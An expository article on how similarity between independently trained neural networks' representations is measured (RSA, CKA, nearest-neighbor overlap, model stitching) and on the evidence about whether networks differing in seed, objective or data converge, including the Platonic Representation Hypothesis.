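# Documented differences between the representations of independently trained neural networks

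## What does it mean for two separately trained networks to represent the world alike?

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. When an image classifier processes a photograph, each layer produces a list with one number per artificial neuron, and the last layer's list gives a score for each class. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. These representations are learned rather than designed. Training starts from random connection weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs do well on some objective.

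Two networks trained separately share no weights, even if they share data, objective or architecture, and nothing in training requires them to encode a dog in the same way. Yet researchers who began comparing models in the mid-2010s often found considerable similarity, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts. According to several hypotheses, this similarity grows as models improve and leads toward a single shared representation. The evidence against convergence comes from many kinds of experiment. Representations vary with the random seed, objective, training images and architecture, and some features of one model have no counterpart in another. How much these differences count against convergence depends on what "alike" means, and researchers define the word in several conflicting ways.

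### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents a network's activations as a table with N rows, one for each input, and D columns, one for each neuron. Two networks then give two tables, X and Y. Subtracting Y from X and measuring the difference fails to show how alike the networks are, even when they compute exactly the same thing.

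The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If the third and seventh neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, two columns of the activation matrix X swap too, but the network's outputs stay the same. Rotating X, or applying any other invertible linear transformation, can also leave the outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights change to match. That layer begins by multiplying X by a weight matrix W, so if X becomes XM and W becomes M⁻¹W for some invertible matrix M, the product is still XW and the rest of the network is unaffected.

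That argument applies to any invertible linear map M, including one that stretches one direction a thousandfold and squashes another. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a comparison should ignore such stretching, as well as rotation and uniform rescaling. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, for two reasons. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, as is common in image networks, a linear map can generally move the inputs' representations anywhere. A score that ignores every invertible linear map then gives the same value for all full-rank representations, so it measures nothing. Second, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so the size of a direction affects what a network learns, and networks from different random starts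 tend to develop similar large directions. Kornblith and colleagues therefore wanted a score that ignores only rotation and uniform rescaling, and most of the later literature has followed them.

### Four ways of comparing

Researchers usually avoid the coordinate problem by comparing relations among inputs. They measure how close "dog" is to "wolf" within each network, then check whether the two results are similar. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

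Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the most direct version. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), where the difficulty was that nobody knew which unit of a computational model corresponded to which recording channel in a brain. The method characterizes a system by the table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, which shows, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, put it, which distinctions the representation emphasizes. For N inputs there are N(N−1)/2 pairs. List the distances for those pairs in each model, and RSA is the correlation between the lists:

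RSA(X, Y) = corr(d_X, d_Y).

Versions differ in the distance and the correlation they use. With Euclidean distance and ordinary (Pearson) correlation, reordering the neurons or rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling the space doesn't change the score, but stretching a single axis does.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works with inner products instead of distances. After subtracting each neuron's mean, one computes

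CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives a helpful reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables of inner products. It runs from 0 to 1 and overlooks the same differences as RSA. Its weighting is peculiar, though. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in terms of each network's principal directions and showed that every pair of directions contributes its squared overlap multiplied by the variance along both. Two networks that agree on a few high-variance directions and on little else can therefore score close to 1.

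Much of CKA's popularity comes from one test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starts and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time. With canonical correlation analysis, an older method whose scores don't change under any invertible linear map, it was 10.6% at best. The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is reasonable for identical architectures but favors finding a match.

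The mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) discards distances altogether. Fix a gallery, the set of inputs among which to look for neighbors. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbors in the first model, N_X(i), and in the second, N_Y(i). Then

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that every input has the same k nearest neighbors in both models. The score does not depend on how far away those neighbors are, their order within the k, or how the remaining inputs are arranged. It does depend heavily on the gallery. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a sparse gallery, an input's nearest neighbor may be nearest only because the gallery contains nothing closer.

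Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made mKNN the standard measure in the debate over convergence. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. They also built a hybrid that applies CKA only to near neighbors, and the trend grew clearer as the neighborhood shrank. Their argument is fair up to a point, but a result that holds only under mKNN is about neighbors, which is less than most readers would expect from the word "representation." Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, call measures like CKA cardinal, because they depend on the size of distances, and measures like mKNN ordinal, because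 they depend only on the order of distances.

Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can make use of another's representation. Cut networks A and B at some layer, and keep the bottom of A and the top of B. Join them with a small trainable layer s, usually linear, and train s alone on B's task while everything else stays frozen. The stitching penalty is what the transplant costs:

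penalty = min over s of loss(B_top ∘ s ∘ A_bottom) − loss(B).

The stitching penalty is in meaningful units, such as percentage points of error. It can depend on direction, since A's representation may work better in B than B's does in A, and it can be negative. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, prefer stitching to CKA because it ignores useless differences. Appending a thousand random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. However, the penalty depends on the task, so networks that stitch well may still differ in any respect the task does not need. A powerful enough stitching layer could also learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching in an untrained bottom half and found a high penalty, especially at later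 layers.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each have a single neuron, so each represents an input as a point on a line. Model A places a dog at 0, a wolf at 1, a car at 6 and a truck at 10. Model B places the same four inputs at 0, 4, 9 and 10.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 4 |
| dog–car | 6 | 9 |
| dog–truck | 10 | 10 |
| wolf–car | 5 | 5 |
| wolf–truck | 9 | 6 |
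| car–truck | 4 | 1 |

In both models, dog and wolf are each other's nearest neighbors, as are car and truck, so mKNN is 1 at k = 1. It is also 1 at k = 2, because for each of the four inputs, the other three are in the same order of distance in both models.

RSA is lower, at about 0.67. Each column of distances sums to 35, the squares in each column sum to 259, and the products across columns sum to 241, so the correlation is (6 × 241 − 35²) / (6 × 259 − 35²) = 221/329. Using ranks instead of raw distances raises it to 0.89, still below 1 because the closest pair overall is dog–wolf in A and car–truck in B. Linear CKA is 0.87. The networks disagree because A hardly separates the two animals and spreads the vehicles apart, while B does the reverse.

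Stitching connects A's bottom half to B's top half. Suppose B's top half identifies an input by where its value falls relative to cut points at 2, 6.5 and 9.5, which are halfway between B's own values. A stitching layer that adds 1.5 to A's values gives 1.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 11.5. All four fall in the correct intervals, so the penalty is zero. The two models therefore match perfectly by mKNN and stitching but not by RSA and CKA, because the scores measure different things.

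A low score also doesn't always mean that two networks hold different information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling or duplication of features can keep raw CKA and RSA low even when the underlying features correspond exactly. Suppose one network carries two uncorrelated features of equal variance once each, and another carries ten copies of the first feature and one of the second. The CKA between them is 11/√202, about 0.77, though both carry the same information. High scores also need care, because wide layers can produce a positive CKA between unrelated representations unless researchers correct for chance.

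### The claims of convergence

Bansal and colleagues described two extremes. In their "snowflakes" scenario, networks that perform equally well have incompatible internal representations, each specific to its training run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representation.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis adopts the second scenario and proposes what the shared representation is. Huh and colleagues write that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners know outside objects only by their shadows. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a model that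 captures either kind well enough ends up with a model of the events. As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations, as measured by mKNN. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, and found that the better language models aligned more closely with the vision models.

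Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Each task and training example rules out some representations, so fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, so two large networks are more likely to converge on it than two small ones. The third is a bias toward simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and they suppose that this tendency strengthens with size.

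All three arguments explain why the set of plausible representations might shrink, but that it shrinks to one is a further claim. The capacity argument assumes that an optimum exists, and it applies to networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar optima. What counts as one representation also depends on which transforms are allowed. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform", and almost any two networks would count as the same if the allowed transforms were broad enough.

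Huh and colleagues do work out one case in which the endpoint is definite. Consider a contrastive learner, a network whose training consists in telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a smooth enough world, the best such network gives two observations a and b the inner product

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

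The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either, then images occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. A network trained on images and a network trained on text therefore reach the same table of inner products, up to a constant.

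This conclusion is stronger than anything the experiments measured. Equal inner products, up to a constant, would put both CKA and RSA at 1, whereas the trend that Huh and colleagues reported rests on shared neighbors. They acknowledge that the one-to-one assumption fails in practice. For example, a sentence cannot convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest instead that two models align only up to a ceiling set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. They also exempt systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts. Both concessions are sensible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute.

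In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) defend a narrower claim, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and models A and B in the worked example would satisfy it completely. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth separately developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that parts of the physical world have compact summaries containing the information relevant far away, and that a wide range of learning systems will come to use those same summaries. Its more recent formal versions rest on natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another once its value is known, and that can be recovered from different parts separately.

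Any of these claims that relies on a similarity score faces a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to wolves at dusk, its pattern of occurrence alone does not determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog or wolf at dusk". Two networks could share that state and score as perfectly aligned, and it would still be unclear whether either one represents dogs. The objection applies more to the phrase "model of reality" than to the measured similarity, which exists whatever the shared states represent.

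Researchers also disagree about whether the similarities or the differences between models deserve more attention. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, told Quanta Magazine that finding what models have in common explains more than cataloging where they differ. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of that paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong and that the differences are more revealing.

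### Geometry, features and behavior

Two separately trained networks can differ in the geometry of their representations, in their individual features, or in their behavior. Similarity in one of these respects does not guarantee similarity in the others.

Geometry is the arrangement of inputs relative to one another, which RSA, CKA and mKNN each partly measure. Features are the separate properties that a network tracks. Researchers look for them in single neurons or extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If one neuron in a layer responds to size and another to furriness, rotating the layer by 45 degrees preserves every distance, so all three scores between the original and rotated layers equal 1. But each neuron now responds to a blend of size and furriness, and neither has an exact counterpart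 in the original layer. Networks can also share features but differ in geometry. Bangachev and colleagues model a representation as a sparse set of attributes that all networks share, multiplied by weights that vary from network to network. In this model, when noise is low, two networks largely agree on neighborhoods because inputs with many attributes in common stay close, but their larger geometry can differ.

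If two networks give different outputs for the same input, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole discrepancy. But Klabunde and colleagues stress that networks can also produce the same outputs from dissimilar representations, and that agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy. Such networks tend to give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy is an even weaker guide to whether representations are similar, because two classifiers that each get 80% of their images right may be failing on entirely different images.

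## Do networks that differ only in their random seed end up with the same representation?

The random seed is a number that determines a network's initial weights and, in many experiments, the order of its training examples. When two networks share their data, objective and architecture, any difference between their representations comes from chance alone. Convergence should be easiest to find in this case, since networks that learn different representations under these conditions are unlikely to learn the same ones when their data and architectures also differ.

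### Image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, ran an early version of this test. They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies had different random starts and nearly identical accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it best. (In these layers, a unit is a filter that the network applies across the whole image.)

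Some units had almost perfect counterparts, but many did not. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A unit in one network may have no counterpart in another even when both networks represent the same information, because they can divide it among their units differently. For example, one might represent human faces with six filters and the other with five, which leaves one filter unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, with a modest loss of accuracy. In the third to fifth layers, prediction was poor even without the penalty, and they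 could not tell whether the networks differed or the mapping had trained badly. Their conclusion that networks share small subspaces but not the individual units that span them is based mainly on results from the first two layers.

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't require matching their units. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. All copies saw the same images in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. Their accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. For each network, they measured the distances between its responses to all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 test images. They then correlated these distances between each pair of networks and squared the correlation to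 get the share of variance the two networks had in common.

The copies were highly similar in the first layer, but shared variance fell to 44% by the last. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, roughly the same as the RSA correlation between models A and B in the worked example above. In a second small architecture, shared variance fell to 71%. In AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, it fell to 62% in the first fully connected layer and rose back to 84% in the penultimate layer. For the small networks, changing the initial weights made about as much difference as training on a separate set of images from the same categories.

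The 44% figure depends partly on the distance measure. Mehrer and colleagues used correlation distance, which is common in neuroscience. With Euclidean distance, the figure for the same layer was 74%. They suspect that Euclidean distance hides some disagreement because it also reflects how active the network is overall. Similarity between networks declined with depth under both measures.

Most of the difference between networks was in how they arranged images within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the representations in each category and compared only the distances between those averages, shared variance in the last layer was 88%. The networks mostly placed dogs at similar distances from trucks, but differed in which dogs they placed close together. This makes sense because the training objective rewards a classifier for separating the categories, not for how it arranges the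 images within them.

Similarity was also highest after the first pass through the training data, and it declined as accuracy improved (r = −0.91). This fits poorly with the idea that networks converge as they get better, though the study compared stages of training in one small architecture rather than finished models of different strengths. Some of the early agreement may come from the architecture rather than from learning. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that untrained vision networks with the same architecture and different seeds already share 72% to 89% of their nearest neighbors. Trained networks share only 9% to 28% with untrained ones, so training replaces most of the neighbors that an untrained network starts with.

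Once the differences appear, they tend to last. In Mehrer and colleagues' experiment, each network kept its own fairly stable arrangement from about the fiftieth pass onward. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes the same pattern in runs that differ only in seed, whose representation maps diverge early in pretraining and remain distinct. The maps illustrate the differences but don't measure them, because the axes are fitted separately for each checkpoint. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that training history can also have a lasting effect on representations. It studied 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received 10,000 updates of common training. By the end, average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, and paired networks gave different predictions for only 2.7%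 of examples, but their representations still differed measurably.

### Language models

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all on the same text. The seed changes both the initial weights and the way documents are packed into batches, so the comparison is slightly less controlled than Mehrer and colleagues'.

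Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five runs per size to follow agreement through training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If two runs assign probabilities p and q in some context, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)],

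which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs of runs, and found four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little; all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use context |
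| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | How to use context better |

The high agreement around step 256 is mostly agreement about word frequencies. As the models begin to use context, they move apart, even though they all keep getting better at predicting text. Larger models then reconverge faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they started. Runs agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They agree less on rare tokens at the end of training than they did before it began.

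One of the five 410-million-parameter runs is an outlier that van der Wal and colleagues had identified by its unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in loss. Including it probably makes the largest models look less alike than they normally are.

Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions follows a similar course. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict linguistic properties such as part of speech from the models' representations. The probes did about equally well across seeds, which indicates that the same information is available in each run, though the runs may arrange it differently.

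Seeds still matter in somewhat larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, including when the data order is fixed and only the initial weights vary. Some measures, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text), varied much less. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that even models that differ only in seed generate distinguishable text. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), an untrained model already favors certain tokens, and this preference remains detectable throughout training.

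Most of this evidence concerns outputs, which are an imperfect guide to representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) made the relationship between the two precise for the last layer in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* A typical language model stores an output vector for each token and scores the token by the inner product of that vector with the current representation. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their output vectors span the whole space, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map.

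Nearly equal output distributions guarantee much less about representations than exactly equal ones do. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models in which each input's representation lies closest to the output vector of its most likely token. In the second model, they rearrange the output vectors and move the input representations with them, so "cat" might be next to "truck" instead of "dog". As they lengthen the output vectors, both models become nearly certain of the same token for each input, so the KL divergence approaches zero while the two arrangements stay different. The construction relies on near-certain predictions, which are more typical of image classification than of language. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, though wider networks had more similar representations in their synthetic experiments.

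Direct comparisons between seeds give more support for convergence. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), three runs of a language model showed very similar patterns of CKA between layers. But those patterns compare layers within a single model, so two runs could share them and still represent inputs differently. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They measured mKNN between 410-million-parameter models from different seeds, and enlarged the gallery from 256 to 16,384 inputs so that the comparison depended on finer distinctions. The overlap between seeds hardly changed, whereas the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

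### Why more data need not remove the differences

The seed can still affect a network's representation no matter how much data there is. Many networks end in a linear layer, which, like the layers described earlier, can undo any invertible linear change V in the representation. The outputs, and therefore the loss, are then the same for every V, so something else in training must determine which V the network ends up with.

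Shi and colleagues prove what determines that choice in a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. An encoder E turns the input x into a representation Ex, and a decoder W turns Ex into a reconstruction WEx. Training minimizes the average squared difference between x and WEx.

The best reconstruction keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. If the columns of U are those directions, every best solution has the form

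E = VUᵀ and W = UV⁻¹

for some invertible V. The inner product between the representations of two inputs x and x′ is then (Uᵀx)ᵀ Ω (Uᵀx′), where Ω = VᵀV. If V is a rotation, Ω is the identity matrix and all distances among the retained directions stay as they were. Otherwise, the representation stretches some directions relative to others.

The next step assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, EEᵀ and WᵀW change at exactly the same rate, so their difference C = EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value C₀ throughout training. At a best solution, EEᵀ equals VVᵀ and WᵀW equals its inverse, which gives

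VVᵀ − (VVᵀ)⁻¹ = C₀.

Each eigenvalue λ of C₀ therefore determines a stretching factor s through s − 1/s = λ, or

s = (λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2.

These factors are also the eigenvalues of Ω. The initial weights fix them, and the data have no influence on them at all.

In a representation with two neurons, if C₀ has eigenvalues 1.5 and −1.5, the factors are 2 and 0.5, so the network doubles squared distances along one direction and halves them along another. In a second run that starts with C₀ = 0, both factors are 1. If the test inputs vary equally in the two directions, the CKA between the runs is 2.5/√8.5, or about 0.86, and more training data will not raise it.

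More generally, the CKA between two runs can equal 1 only if their lists of stretching factors are proportional. This has probability zero when the initial values of C₀ are independent and continuously distributed. Shi and colleagues also bound the probability that the CKA is close to 1, and the bound depends on the test inputs and the initialization but not on the training data.

Two common changes to training remove this freedom. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which makes EEᵀ and WᵀW equal at the end of training and determines Ω uniquely for a given training set. Tying the weights, so that W is always Eᵀ, makes Ω the identity. In either case only a rotation remains free, and rotations don't affect CKA or RSA with Euclidean distance. Starting from very small weights has nearly the same effect, because C₀ is then close to zero.

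Even without these changes, runs on the same data retain the same directions U, and hence the same information, but weight those directions differently. An input also keeps the same k nearest neighbors across runs if the gap between the k-th and the next is large enough compared with the stretching that the different weights cause.

The main predictions held in experiments on linear autoencoders. Without weight decay or another constraint, none of 48 pairs of runs met the chosen standards of agreement on CKA, distances or neighbors at any finite training-set size, and none of 500 did in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

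Several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with a linear output stage on CIFAR-5m, a large set of CIFAR-like images. At 250,000 images, weight decay did produce agreement on distances in all 96 pairs. But all 96 pairs without weight decay also agreed on neighbors at that size, although Shi and colleagues had predicted unreliable agreement. Small initial weights also worked less well than weight decay, contrary to prediction. When they trained the output stage by an approximation of gradient flow, starting with C₀ at or near zero should have made agreement on distances reliable at both training-set sizes, but it did not. The theorem's mechanism was present in these networks but explained only part of the difference between seeds. Mehrer and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their networks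 had a little weight decay and still diverged. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised shared variance from 44% to 64.7% at best.

The optimizer can matter as much as an explicit penalty. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a family of deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps on random batches of data. They prove that two such networks learn the same representation up to rotation, even if their widths, depths and training data differ. This doesn't conflict with Shi and colleagues' theorem about gradient flow, which lacks the small implicit penalty that finite, noisy steps create. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) notes that infinitely many equally good solutions are not aligned, so the alignment comes from the optimizer, not the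 loss. Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways the alignment can fail.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) reach a compatible result for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Networks that compute the same function can have very different representations, but the range is much narrower if they must also withstand noise in their weights. This affects Huh and colleagues' case for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes more tasks, greater capacity and a bias toward simple solutions as causes of convergence. The first two act through the loss, which does not depend on V when the output layer is linear. Only the bias toward simple solutions could determine which representation the network learns, and how strongly it does so depends on how the network is trained.

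## How far do the training objective and the training data shape a representation?

Networks that differ only in their seed arrange inputs somewhat differently, mainly within categories. Models in practical use also differ in their training objectives and data, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that these differences matter less as models improve. Image models are a good test of this prediction because researchers train them in several quite different ways. Supervised models learn to predict labels that people assigned. Self-supervised models learn from images alone, for example by matching two altered copies of one photograph or by filling in hidden patches. Image-text models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match images with their captions.

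### Changing only the loss

The mildest change keeps the architecture, images and labels, and alters only the loss, the formula that training minimizes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet with nine different losses and eight runs for each. The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, is

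loss = −z_c + log Σ exp(z_k),

where z_k is the network's score for class k, c is the correct class, and the sum runs over all classes. It falls as the correct score pulls ahead of the others. Most of the alternatives add a penalty, for example on large scores, or rescale the scores. Squared error instead gives the correct class a fixed target score and every other class a target of zero.

Whichever loss the networks used, CKA between them was high in most layers. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network, but in the penultimate layer they were large. Kornblith and colleagues measured how tightly the images of a class cluster there:

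R² = 1 − (mean cosine distance within classes) / (mean cosine distance overall).

The table gives the class separation for five of the losses. A value of 1 means that the representations of all images in a class point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are no closer together than those of images in general. The last two columns give accuracy at recognizing car models, a new task for these networks. For the "frozen" column, a linear classifier used the unchanged penultimate layer. For the "fine-tuned" column, the whole network was trained further on cars.

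| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

The squared-error networks do as well as the others on ImageNet, but their penultimate layer has lost most of the information that distinguishes one car from another. Fine-tuning brings every network to about 91% accuracy, which fits the finding that the earlier layers are similar. The training loss therefore affects how much of the arrangement of images within a category remains in the penultimate layer.

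Networks with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can differ in how well they separate classes. With cosine softmax, raising one parameter from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77, while accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%. This doesn't refute the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which allows less capable networks to differ. They rank models by how many tasks they solve, and by that standard the softmax networks are the most capable of the nine kinds.

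### Models group by objective

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) reports the largest comparison across objectives. It covers 64 vision models with between 12 million and 1.4 billion parameters, of which 30 were supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image-text. Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of models on each of 23 image datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, satellite pictures and medical images.

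This gives 2,016 similarity scores per dataset. Ciernik and colleagues correlated these scores between each pair of datasets to test whether models that are alike on one dataset are also alike on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The pattern of similarity among models is therefore fairly stable, but the similarity of two models depends partly on the images used to measure it. Pairs of models with moderate similarity varied most from one dataset to the next. The rankings from the aircraft and medical datasets matched few of the others.

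Ciernik and colleagues mapped the models by similarity. The image-text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed distinct clusters, but the models did not obviously group by architecture or size. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture.

Self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarities to one another and to other models were the most consistent across datasets. Supervised models' similarities were the least consistent, especially when they were compared with image-text models. A group of models can be perfectly consistent even if some of them are very dissimilar, as long as the same pairs are dissimilar on every dataset.

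Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether two models that both do well on a dataset represent it similarly, as they should if good models converge. This was largely true on narrow datasets such as flowers or pets, where they found no pairs of accurate models with dissimilar representations. On ImageNet they found many such pairs, and the relation between two models' similarity and their gap in accuracy was weaker than on any of the other 22 datasets.

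Their explanation is that varied photographs offer many clues, including the background, so several strategies work, while fewer features are useful for telling similar flowers apart. They also note that many of the models were trained on ImageNet itself and may have learned features peculiar to it. Either way, they conclude that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds for only some sets of images.

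### Separating the objective from the data

Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping by objective is confounded with training data. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, which contain billions of captioned images. All the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, were supervised, and no image-text model was trained on either version of ImageNet. The image-text models may therefore resemble one another because of their objective, their data or both. A follow-up analysis with six reference models held architecture and size fixed across the three objectives, but the training data still differed. Its image-text ResNet-50 was trained on 400 million captioned web images, and its self-supervised ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet.

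The contrast between supervised and self-supervised models is cleaner, since 21 of the 30 supervised models and 16 of the 20 self-supervised ones were trained on the same 1,000-category ImageNet. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) removed the difference in images completely by comparing 35 models all trained on that dataset. It grouped the models into families by both architecture and objective. Under both RSA and CKA, average similarity within families exceeded average similarity between families by nearly four standard deviations. That gap reflects architecture as well as objective, but the two measures also separated supervised from self-supervised models of the same architecture, most clearly for convolutional networks (which apply small filters across the image). A measure that first fits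 a linear map from one model to the other separated the families less well, which suggests that a linear map can undo part of the difference.

Medical models show a similar but modest effect. *MOSAIC* (2026) compares models that analyze microscope images of tissue. Sharing a training objective raised similarity by 0.076 on average, and sharing an architecture family raised it by 0.051. The effect of the objective was positive in every group of models and under all seven similarity measures.

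Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) appear to disagree in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They decomposed the similarity structure of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. They conclude that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, explains how widely a model's dimensions are shared.

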